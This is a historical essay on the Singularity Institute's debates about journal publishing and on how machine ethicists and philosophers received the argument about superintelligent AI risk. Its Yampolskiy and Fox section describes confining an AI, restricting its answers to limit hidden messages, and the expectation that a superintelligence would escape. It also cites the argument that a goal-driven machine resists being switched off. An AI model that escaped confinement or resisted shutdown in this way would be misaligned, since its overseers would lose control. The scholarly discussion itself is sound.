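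So the translation made the paper sound respectable, but it also exposed a gap in the proposal that better wording could not fix. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but had left it out because the paper did not go into enough detail about building the machine.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, searched for the philosophers' terms and found that some of Dai's own objections to Yudkowsky's theory were already standard objections to theories of this kind. Dai asked what Yudkowsky had added to those theories. Muehlhauser did not know whether the proposal avoided the usual problems, and admitted he had tried to read the paper several times and given up in confusion. This exchange is probably the best evidence in the discussion for Muehlhauser's view, since Dai found decades of relevant criticism by searching for a few terms.

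### Yudkowsky's doubt

Yudkowsky asked people whether they agreed that publishing a paper in a philosophy journal would let academics talk about its ideas "without losing face", but that somebody would have to write a separate essay for anyone, including philosophers, who actually wanted to understand them. He had tried to read an article on informed desires by the philosopher David Sobel, which Muehlhauser had recommended as a major work on the subject, but had stopped after a couple of pages.

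Muehlhauser agreed that Sobel's article was a bad model. But several readers replied that most of the academic philosophy they had read was clear. One was baffled that Yudkowsky, who often cited academic philosophers, could mean the remark seriously. Yudkowsky conceded that Bostrom wrote clearly and that his own 2004 paper needed rewriting.

They also disagreed about whom the institute should write for. Yudkowsky cared about the general public and competent researchers in artificial general intelligence (AI with a human range of abilities). If a philosopher had something to contribute, he wanted it in plain English. Muehlhauser answered that those researchers read *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, so an author who wanted to reach them should learn to write for such journals. Yudkowsky also said that only he and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, could write papers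 of this kind, and he was busy with a book.

### The case against

Muehlhauser changed his mind within weeks. In April 2011 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, got to know the institute (SIAI) and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that articles on websites seemed to get more attention than the same articles in journals. Journal articles also took a lot of time, money and expertise, and reviewers were averse to novelty. He thought it was easier to collaborate with established academics and influence them than to publish in journals oneself.

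By December he was the institute's director. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he added that journals took four months to two years to publish an article, and that much of an author's work was tweaking it after acceptance. The institute wanted to solve problems quickly, and nobody there needed tenure. He estimated that it had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the thinking already done.

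Muehlhauser described the Polymath Project, which the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers started on his blog in 2009, as a better way to work. Gowers invited anyone to help with an unsolved problem, and 27 people solved it in 37 days, writing 800 mathematical comments. Muehlhauser said that the institute's supporters had made progress on decision theory in much the same way. But two of the commenters on Gowers's blog had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and other mathematicians would have listened to them anywhere.

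Readers of the April post offered evidence for both sides. One had just read a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation that named three inspirations: Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", published online in 2001. This reader still favoured journals. Another mentioned Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers he posted online and never published in a journal. Somebody wondered whether anyone would have noticed the proof if Perelman had been unknown. A commenter also defended peer review for readers outside a specialism, who cannot easily tell whether an author has misdescribed earlier work and so rely on referees to check.

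### What are papers for?

Muehlhauser soon defended papers again. In June 2012 Alyssa Vance argued in a LessWrong post, "Why Academic Papers Are a Terrible Discussion Forum", that papers appear late, sit behind paywalls, find few readers and reward conformity. Muehlhauser answered point by point in a comment that opens with the claim he was disputing, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*.

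He agreed that papers were a bad place for discussion. He had just had a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and two others that covered more than a 20-page paper could. But he thought papers were useful in other ways. He said that busy people use peer review to decide what to read, and that a paper saves explaining the same thing to each of them. Papers also showed that the institute could do research, and they forced its staff to write clearly and connect their claims to earlier work. He again mentioned "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which discussed questions that philosophers had debated for centuries but cited nobody.

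Vance had good replies. He argued that if most readers found the papers on the institute's website, it could post a well-organised essay with references and skip the journal. He also argued that academic prestige came mainly from posts at elite universities, which most of the institute's people did not have. He suspected that academics who gave the lack of peer review as their reason for ignoring the institute would have ignored it anyway, and asked which of them had ever changed their minds. Muehlhauser said he was still collecting such cases and had no permission to share most of them, but he named two people, Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny, who had come to the subject through Bostrom's article "Astronomical Waste".

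Vance also knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one article published. Muehlhauser replied that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals. If a journal wanted 30 hours of useless revisions, the institute could go to another one. He was right, but the journals that are hardest to get into also impress other academics most, so by switching, the institute would have lost some of the prestige he hoped for.

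### Holden Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012, a month before this exchange, Holden Karnofsky published the institute's most thorough outside assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. GiveWell's blog had already published his opinion that AI carried enormous risks, that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, and that the institute was not a strong choice for donors (GiveWell, 2010). The 2012 assessment gave his reasons at length.

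His first objection was to the plan to prove in advance that a machine's goals were safe. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at over 90 per cent even if a hundred of the best-qualified people checked the proof.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the highest-scoring action by itself. He believed that even a very capable AI could run as a tool, and he had found almost nothing by the institute that explained why it could not. He also thought it over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless for the AI that people actually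 built.

Karnofsky doubted the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements and published little for the size of its staff, who seemed to him more focused on LessWrong posts and "rationality training". He also saw no good evidence for the staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational. Benign inventions with an obvious commercial use would have impressed him as well, because they would have tested the institute against something other than its own opinion. He did not ask for journal articles in particular. He took the danger seriously and had read a very large share of the institute's output, but he still could not find a clear answer to his objections. That supports Muehlhauser's March 2011 point about scattered arguments, although a clear essay on a website would have served Karnofsky just as well as an article.

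In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. But he pointed out that the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk that discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and said the book completely ignored the larger field of machine ethics. He also summarised Yudkowsky's reply that AI tools can have hidden dangers too, so people would still need experts to find them. He added that developers would be tempted to turn tools into agents, because agents are more powerful.

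He said output was low because the institute had first built a community that could supply the mathematicians and money for a proper research team, which would cost at least a few million dollars a year. He also described a division of labour in which the Future of Humanity Institute could use Oxford's name to publish articles and books, while the Singularity Institute could do work that looked strange to academics. One reader found it unsettling that the Singularity Institute still called this an early stage after more than ten years.

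### The publication record

According to *Three new papers on AI risk*, the institute's staff and associates had five peer-reviewed publications in the twelve years up to 2011, none of them in a journal. Two were chapters by Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, two were papers at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and one was a chapter in a book on the same subject.

MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that more publications were forthcoming in 2012 than in all past years combined. It listed eight, but four slipped into 2013 or later. The final count for 2012 was still eight because the institute added four conference papers. Hibbard, whose paper the machine ethics symposium had rejected in 2005, wrote two of these. Of the four papers the institute's own staff had expected to publish that year, only one came out on time.

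Karnofsky's critique can't have caused much of this increase. The staff wrote their delayed chapters during 2011 and 2012, and the institute must have submitted most of the other papers before he posted the critique.

In early 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, turned to technical research. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers MIRI published itself, four written for journals (two still under review), four book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. MIRI published most of the new technical work as reports on its website. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky planned to describe the open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

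### Who was right by 2014?

The sceptics were right about delay, as the delayed papers show. They were only partly right about the work involved, because explaining a difficult idea properly took a lot of time wherever it was published. MIRI estimated that an interview took a few hours of staff time and an in-depth blog post took between 10 and 60 hours. But one technical paper on self-modifying programs took about two months of researchers' time, even though MIRI published it without a journal.

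The early papers hardly tested the prediction that reviewers would reject strange ideas, because most of them went to sympathetic editors. Muehlhauser said that referees' comments had significantly improved two of his chapters, including "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", which he wrote with Louie Helm for machine ethicists and philosophers. But he worried that *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, would reject an article he wrote with Bostrom as too philosophical. It may be the same article that the two published in *Think*, a philosophy journal, in early 2014. These publications reached only the first step on the four-step scale of uptake, and mostly in the friendlier parts of academia.

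Websites seem to have reached more people than journals, though there are no figures for journal readers to compare. MIRI's most popular post of 2013, on when AI would arrive, had about 15,500 page views. Yudkowsky's long paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion had about 3,500, not counting downloads of the paper itself. Page views also don't show whether the readers were academics.

There is little evidence that articles won over donors, as Muehlhauser had hoped. In a December 2011 video, he credited Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from that summer's fundraising drive, and he named no donor who had been persuaded by a journal article. MIRI had no quantitative way to measure the effects of its writing, so it is unknown whether articles reduced repeated misunderstandings.

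He was closer to the truth about style. According to MIRI, the most common complaint from top researchers was that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend. MIRI heard this in conversation, without needing referees, but had to write differently to address it. By then, Muehlhauser could find earlier related academic work for every open problem that Yudkowsky had described. He concluded that researchers could study many of the problems as ordinary logic, economics or computer science, without mentioning Friendly AI, but he warned that people who did so often produced work of no use to MIRI. The dispute about peer review continued, and *Publish or perish* later took it up in relation to machine-learning conferences.

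Two named readers of "Astronomical Waste" are weak evidence that journal articles attracted recruits, though Beckstead did go on to write a philosophy dissertation on the importance of the far future. MIRI relied more on meeting people. Its five workshops in 2013 drew 35 researchers, most of them under 30. Fifteen had a PhD, and only three were assistant professors or higher. Many graduate students were asking MIRI for research topics, but experienced professors were not, so MIRI planned to publish short project descriptions that students could take to their supervisors.

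To reach the professors, MIRI fell back on an April 2011 idea of working through an established academic. In 2013 its staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and they planned to promote the book and write a reading guide to it in 2014.

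## Did machine ethics accept the argument about superintelligent machines?

In 2005, the reviewers for machine ethicists' first symposium rejected Bill Hibbard's paper on superintelligence, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. Hibbard argued that people cannot change the motives that evolution gave them but can choose the motives of machines. He wanted machines to value everyone's long-term happiness and to attend most to the least happy. He recognized that such a machine might kill people it could not make happy, so he suggested that it keep counting a dead person as maximally unhappy.

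Critics online had told Hibbard that this machine would fill the world with smiling dolls. He replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise people better than we do and would keep relearning how. That helps only if somebody has given the machine the right standard to learn from, which is the hard part. His main proposal was a political movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines. This proposal was an odd fit for a meeting about programming computers to follow moral theories, so the rejection is weak evidence of hostility to the idea.

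### What machine ethicists were building

Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, and the philosopher Colin Allen surveyed the field in *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in November 2008. On their blog that autumn, Wallach and Allen (2008) rated six ways to stop robots from harming people. They saw almost no chance of keeping robots out of situations with unpredictable results. They also thought it was too late to keep robots unarmed, since a robotic cannon had killed nine South African soldiers the year before. The remaining question was how to make the machines behave well.

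Programmers could give a robot rules, such as the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Wallach and Allen thought rules had a moderate chance of success, mainly in narrow settings. A robot programmed to protect people from harm would have to know that a surgeon holding a knife over a patient is not attacking anyone.

They gave the same rating to a single principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number, which seems to tell a doctor to kill a healthy person in the waiting room for organs that would save five others. A machine would also need enormous knowledge and computing power to work out which action does the most good. They found it more promising to educate a robot like a child, so that it learns what people consider right and wrong, but the learning methods of 2008 were too limited for that. Human-like empathy and an ability to read social cues would help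 with all these approaches.

Wallach and Allen were thinking of fairly weak machines. They expected computer scientists to spend the next five to ten years on systems for limited settings, such as finance, medicine and the home. They wrote that engineers were far from building robots that could rival human intelligence or threaten human existence, and that nobody could know whether such robots were possible. A decade later, Wallach, Gomes and colleagues were still using a typical problem of this kind in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*: should a care robot deliver a patient's medicine on time or stop to recharge its battery? Programmers who get this wrong may harm a patient, but they can then correct the program.

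### Two short papers in Tokyo

In October 2009, Singularity Institute researcher Carl Shulman and two co-authors presented two three-page papers on the subject at a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) set out three assumptions that machine ethicists usually made: the machines would be more capable than existing ones but less capable than people, engineers would improve the designs step by step, and the machines would operate in a society of people.

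Shulman and his co-authors agreed that this described the near future well. It also makes the problem much easier, because people can switch off a machine that is weaker than they are, and they can learn from small mistakes before they make large ones. They might not be able to do either with a machine that matches or surpasses them. Shulman and his co-authors wanted researchers to study such a machine in advance because it could have very large effects.

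Their other paper was about consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results. Some machine ethicists had proposed it as the organising principle for a moral machine. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) replied that consequentialism is a family of theories, with many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. A theory that counts only pleasure needs a scale of experiences from pleasure to pain, as pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala (2013) note in a summary of the paper, and a theory that counts satisfied desires needs a different measure.

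Another choice is how to combine different people's well-being. Suppose that one world has 10 people with a well-being of 8 each and another has 100 people with a well-being of 2 each. A machine that maximises total well-being would choose the second world, where the total is 200 rather than 80, while one that maximises the average would choose the first, where the average is 8 rather than 2. Ten independent two-way choices like this would produce 1,024 different theories.

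Shulman and his co-authors also argued that a human utilitarian usually has ordinary scruples as well, while a human-level machine built on such a theory would have them only if somebody built them in. They concluded that machine ethics could not fully succeed without moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements. A machine ethicist could accept this conclusion without believing in superintelligence. Wallach and Allen had already acknowledged that the variety of consequentialist theories was a serious difficulty.

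### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm made the most detailed case. They shared a draft, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", with LessWrong's readers. One reader complained in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* that its central character disappeared halfway through. The published title used "intelligence explosion" instead of "singularity".

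The character is a genie. It announces that it will return in fifty years and then enforce, throughout the universe and for ever, whatever consistent moral principles you give it. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone happens to mention. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

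1. A superintelligent machine would be powerful enough to reach its goals in ways that nobody expected.
2. It would act on those goals literally, without the common sense that people use to fill the gaps in an instruction.
3. The moral theories and rules that people have proposed seem to lead to terrible results when something so powerful applies them literally.
4. Human values are complex and partly hidden from us, so we cannot simply write down a better theory.
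5. We should therefore look for a way to have the machine pursue the values we would hold under better conditions.

One obvious objection to the second premise is that a machine clever enough to rebuild the world would understand what its makers had meant. Muehlhauser and Helm would answer that a machine can understand a wish without having the goal of fulfilling it. The premise is then about how engineers will install goals. In a footnote, they say they mean a future machine with an explicit formula for the value of each state of the world. They set aside reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards, although these were the learning agents that researchers were building.

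They support the third premise with examples. If programmers define pleasure by the brain activity that makes a sensation pleasant, a machine that maximises pleasure might keep everyone lying on the ground in constant bliss. If they define it as any reward signal, the machine might build trillions of tiny minds and maximise each one's signal. A machine that minimises suffering could painlessly kill everybody. One that satisfies desires could rewire people to want only what is easy to provide.

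In their view, rules do no better. If programmers add a rule that isn't one of the machine's goals, the machine will treat it as an obstacle and may delete the rule or build a second machine without it. If they instead include "do not harm humans" among the goals, they have to define "harm" and "human", which raises the same problems.

Muehlhauser and Helm also reject learning from examples. They quote a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well, but somebody then realised that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the rest on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, since they took it second-hand from a critique of AI, but networks can learn the wrong pattern.

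They admit that they can't show that every moral theory would fail, and they list more than a dozen that they have no space to test, including W. D. Ross's theory of several duties, the kind that the Andersons preferred. This was a bad omission, because a machine ethicist could read the whole chapter without finding a specific objection to some of the field's best-known work.

Muehlhauser and Helm draw on psychology to support the fourth premise. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking for a reason. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons, but weaker evidence that their values are complicated. Muehlhauser and Helm rely more on studies of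 how the brain assigns value to support that claim.

Muehlhauser and Helm draw their proposal from philosophers' "ideal preference" theories, which include Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". If Mary wants cake but wishes she did not want it, a machine could act on the wish. They think this approach would leave room for moral progress and might remove some contradictions. They also list many unsolved problems, including whose values to use, how to idealise them and whether different people's values would converge.

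They do suggest one place to start. The brain seems to have a habitual system for valuing things and a more deliberate one, and people may choose inconsistently because the two compete. If the deliberate system is consistent, researchers might be able to extract a person's real preferences from it. But they would have to learn those preferences from data about people's brains and behaviour, so the tank problem could recur. A method might find a pattern that fits all the data but isn't what the person values.

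### From a mortgage to the end of the world

Another attempt, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for a Cambridge handbook, starts from problems that readers already recognised. Its first example is a bank that uses machine learning to assess mortgage applications. The program isn't given applicants' race, but its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. It may be using addresses as a substitute for race, and if it is a complicated neural network, nobody may be able to find out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that software that takes over social decisions should be open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that an identifiable person should be responsible for its mistakes.

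To introduce more general machines, they first describe a toaster, whose designer can picture what will happen inside it and make each event safe. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not do this. If they could have predicted every move, the program would have played no better than they did. They could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

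A general AI that worked in thousands of settings would be even harder to predict. Its engineers could not check its behaviour in every one, so they would have to check what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss superintelligence and existential risk only in the last part, after considering whether machines could have moral status.

This is good framing in Frickel and Gross's sense, and the mortgage example looks especially well chosen now that biased algorithms are a central topic in AI ethics. But a reader can agree with everything about the bank without going on to accept the argument about superintelligent machines. An auditor who works out why a program rejects certain applicants is working on one of the chapter's research problems, but that work doesn't show whether machines will surpass people.

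### "A wrong approach"

Roman Yampolskiy tried the opposite strategy with a 2011 conference paper titled "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, an expanded version he wrote with Fox for the philosophy journal *Topoi*, has a milder title but still says that rapid growth in the ethics and safety of intelligent machines "has not brought real progress". Yampolskiy and Fox complain that most papers are only arguments about which traditional school of ethics to program into a machine.

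They want machines that are stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than machines that deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain answers. Even a machine that could predict how people would answer any moral question would not satisfy them, because it could predict the answers without caring about them.

Yampolskiy and Fox's own programme has a short-term and a long-term part. In the short term, engineers could confine a machine and ask it only "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test. The machine could say which to try first. If it is wrong or lying, the scientist loses three years but can then test the other. Such a short answer also leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy and Fox regard confinement as a stopgap because a superintelligent machine would probably find a way out.

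The long-term problem is to design a machine that remains safe through thousands of generations of improving itself. They concede that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb may be an obstacle. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness, so a machine might be unable to prove that a successor using the same reasoning is safe. In the meantime, they want review boards, like those for medical experiments, to restrict research on general AI, and they call for separate journals and conferences.

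Still, Yampolskiy and Fox need machine ethics more than the conference title suggests. Their safe machine has to pursue human values, which they describe as complex and inconsistent, so somebody has to decide which values to include. They also want the experts who review questions for a confined machine to know the latest work in machine ethics.

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, criticised machine ethics on grounds that did not depend on superintelligence. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), he argued that building ethics into a machine may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. This also applies to a perfectly engineered safe machine, since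 its owner might use it badly.

### How machine ethicists answered

Machine ethicists gave few direct answers before 2015. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* could not reply to most of these papers because it came out before all of them except Hibbard's, and the later papers were criticizing its remarks about human-level robots. The Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2011, did include a chapter on self-improving machines by J. Storrs Hall. Hall was optimistic, and had suggested elsewhere that intelligent machines might be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm objected that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with whatever in human minds and societies explains the lower crime rate.

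The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime were more dismissive. In *just an artifact*, they call the fear of ambitious, selfish AI exaggerated. They argue that people design, commission and operate computers, and that computers can magnify human mistakes, but so can levers, pulleys and organised government. This is a fair reply to stories about robots that resent their masters, but Omohundro's argument does not require a selfish machine, only one with a goal that it can pursue better if nobody switches it off.

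Wallach did more than anyone else to bring the two groups together. He attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and was struck by how few people from machine ethics were there. He and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Bart Selman then proposed a series of workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, paid for the workshops.

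By this time AI researchers were talking about "value alignment". According to Wallach and colleagues, few of them had known that machine ethicists had already worked on a similar problem for about a decade. At the workshops, the AI researchers doubted that ethicists had much to offer and thought they made things too complicated. The ethicists thought the AI researchers' proposals were naive.

In her chapter of the workshops' report, the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a disagreement between value alignment researchers and machine ethicists. Many value alignment researchers would be satisfied with a machine whose goals perfectly matched its users' values, even if it did no moral reasoning of its own. Machine ethicists want the machine itself to have some ability to make moral decisions, and many of them think this may be the only reliable way to make it safe. They also doubt that a formula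 can treat justice or dignity as just another preference to satisfy. For example, a robot that doesn't understand freedom may keep people "safe" by locking them in.

Researchers in value alignment reply that this is the kind of mistake they are trying to prevent. Yampolskiy and Fox had gone further and argued that a machine should make no serious moral judgement about people unless we are confident it is the one we would want. A very powerful machine's mistake might be impossible to reverse, which is a good reason for their caution. But Vallor's locked-in person is a problem for ordinary robots too, so the two sides would still disagree even if superintelligence were impossible.

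### How far did the idea get?

Outsiders began to get their work published in 2009, which is the first step on the scale of uptake. Most of it appeared at conferences and in collections that were broad in scope or sympathetic to the subject. James Moor, a philosopher who had written an influential classification of ethical machines, co-edited the book that included Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, so at least one prominent machine ethicist was willing to consider the subject.

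The second step, replies from members of the field, is harder to judge. Bryson and Kime discussed the general worry, and Vallor gave a serious answer to value alignment, but machine ethicists seem to have published hardly any detailed replies to the papers by Shulman, Muehlhauser and their co-authors. One library catalogue lists 37 later works that cite Brundage's article, most of them from 2020 or after. That is a respectable number for a specialised article, but some of the citations may be passing mentions, and someone can cite Brundage on the limits of machine ethics without caring about superintelligence.

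Few machine ethicists took the third step of making powerful machines their own research topic, and there is no sign of posts or courses in machine ethics devoted to them. The argument for existential risk was slightly better received in conversation. At one Hastings workshop, Russell asked whether even a ten per cent chance of superintelligence within fifty years would not justify starting work on its safety. Everyone there agreed that the possibility deserved serious attention. But the group included AI researchers as well as ethicists, and all of them had chosen to attend workshops funded by people worried about advanced AI.

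Later reference works usually keep the subjects apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* includes a section called "Singularity and Value Alignment" as one debate within AI ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers privacy, manipulation, opacity and bias before the ethics of the machines themselves. In 2025, Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* still treated machine ethics and value alignment as two paradigms. Machine ethicists typically ask how a machine should combine moral considerations, while alignment researchers tend to ask how it should combine the views of different people.

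### Why did so few machine ethicists take it up?

People who wrote at length about moral machines, such as Wallach, Allen and the Andersons, mostly wrote about subjects other than the argument about superintelligent machines. Machine ethics was a small field, so few people were available to reply to the argument, but the field's size does not explain why these writers mostly focused on other subjects.

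Their different assumptions explain more. Wallach and Allen had explained why they concentrated on limited machines in 2008, before Shulman's papers or Yampolskiy's attack, and many of their colleagues agreed with them for years. Vallor and Bekey, writing about robots that learn, report that most AI researchers considered general AI a long-term prospect at best, while machines that outperformed people at particular tasks already existed. A programmer could test a rule for a care robot. Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment about a genie could help the programmer find fault with that rule, but it didn't provide a better one to try.

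The nearer problems also had funding. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million in grants over five years for university research on machine ethics in autonomous robots, according to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*. This fits Fujimura's finding that scientists move towards problems they can finish and get funded.

Machine ethicists may have had another reason to avoid talk of extinction. In *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, Wallach suggests that progress in machine ethics could calm some public fears about technology, and warns that restrictions would slow research. The argument about superintelligence was likely to increase those fears, and Yampolskiy and Fox were asking for restrictions. It is only a guess that this discouraged machine ethicists from discussing extinction, since Wallach himself later helped to organise the Hastings workshops.

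Yampolskiy's rudeness can't have helped, but it came too late to be the main reason the argument got little response. The 2009 papers had also been largely ignored, though they were polite about machine ethics and granted that its assumptions suited the near future. There is no report of a machine ethicist losing interest in superintelligence because of Yampolskiy's title.

The rise of AI ethics came later still. *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review essay, describes how the subject moved from speculation about what happens after a singularity to privacy, fairness, bias and other immediate effects on society. Wallach and colleagues recall that biased algorithms received little or no attention at Puerto Rico or at their first workshop in 2015, but became central over the next two years. This shift helps explain why interest in superintelligence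 did not grow much in the field afterwards, but it came too late to explain why there was so little by 2014.

By then people in AI safety had also largely stopped trying to persuade machine ethicists. MIRI turned to technical research in 2013. The LessWrong reading list *ai risk bibliography draft* left out most of the machine ethics literature because that work did not discuss existential risk.

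## How did philosophers receive the argument for existential risk?

The people who made the argument about superintelligence were outsiders in machine ethics, but one of them, Nick Bostrom, already had a job in philosophy, and from 2005 he also ran an institute. He had argued in *Futures*, a journal of futures studies, that there was a substantial chance of machines outsmarting people within 50 years, and had replied to five commentators in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*.

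### An Oxford address

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. As Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin wanted to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. A small part of the gift funded the Future of Humanity Institute for three years.

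Bostrom hired three researchers, including the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. According to Sandberg's history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the staff produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. The Singularity Institute published far less.

Few of the Oxford papers were about AI, though. Sandberg recalls that the staff felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, and that outside members of the faculty sat on the hiring panels. The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one worry among several until 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risks and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

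Bostrom's academic affiliation helped him bring people together. Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, presented at a conference in January 2011, where the institute circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. In 2013 Stuart Russell gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) treats Bostrom's joint work with Yudkowsky as the symbolic entry of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia.

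But Oxford's reputation could only get philosophers to consider the argument. They still needed a version they could examine premise by premise, and someone outside the institute wrote it.

### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he published *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). He had first come across the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009. In the paper, he called the academic resistance to the idea "a shame" and guessed that the idea's speculative flavour was the cause. He wanted to state the argument so formally that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to choose a premise to deny.

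Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
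4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a simulated brain might have no real mind, but they can still accept that it would be AI in Chalmers's sense, because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour. The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have some, should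 be able to do it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, he points out, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and they can usually improve a learning algorithm too. Chalmers thinks that even if brain simulation came first, it would help people find an extendible method.

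The third premise is I. J. Good's argument, broken into small steps. If the first AI+ designs a machine more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, and each new machine does the same, there will eventually be AI++. This works only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis".

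If AI++ needs 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the machines never exceed their starting intelligence by more than about 21 per cent.

Chalmers thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not by 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He also warned that AI might end the human race, but his four-line argument doesn't imply this without a further claim about what values a superintelligent machine would have. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a LessWrong summary, explains that for Chalmers the answer depends partly on an old philosophical dispute. If David Hume was right that values are independent of intelligence, the designers have to get the machine's values right. If Immanuel Kant was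 right, a more rational machine will have better values, so a Kantian could accept every premise of the argument and still welcome the result.

According to the same summary, sympathisers would be pleased to have a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind to cite. They had lacked such an article when they argued over journals, and this one came from someone whose career did not depend on the subject.

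### Twenty-six replies

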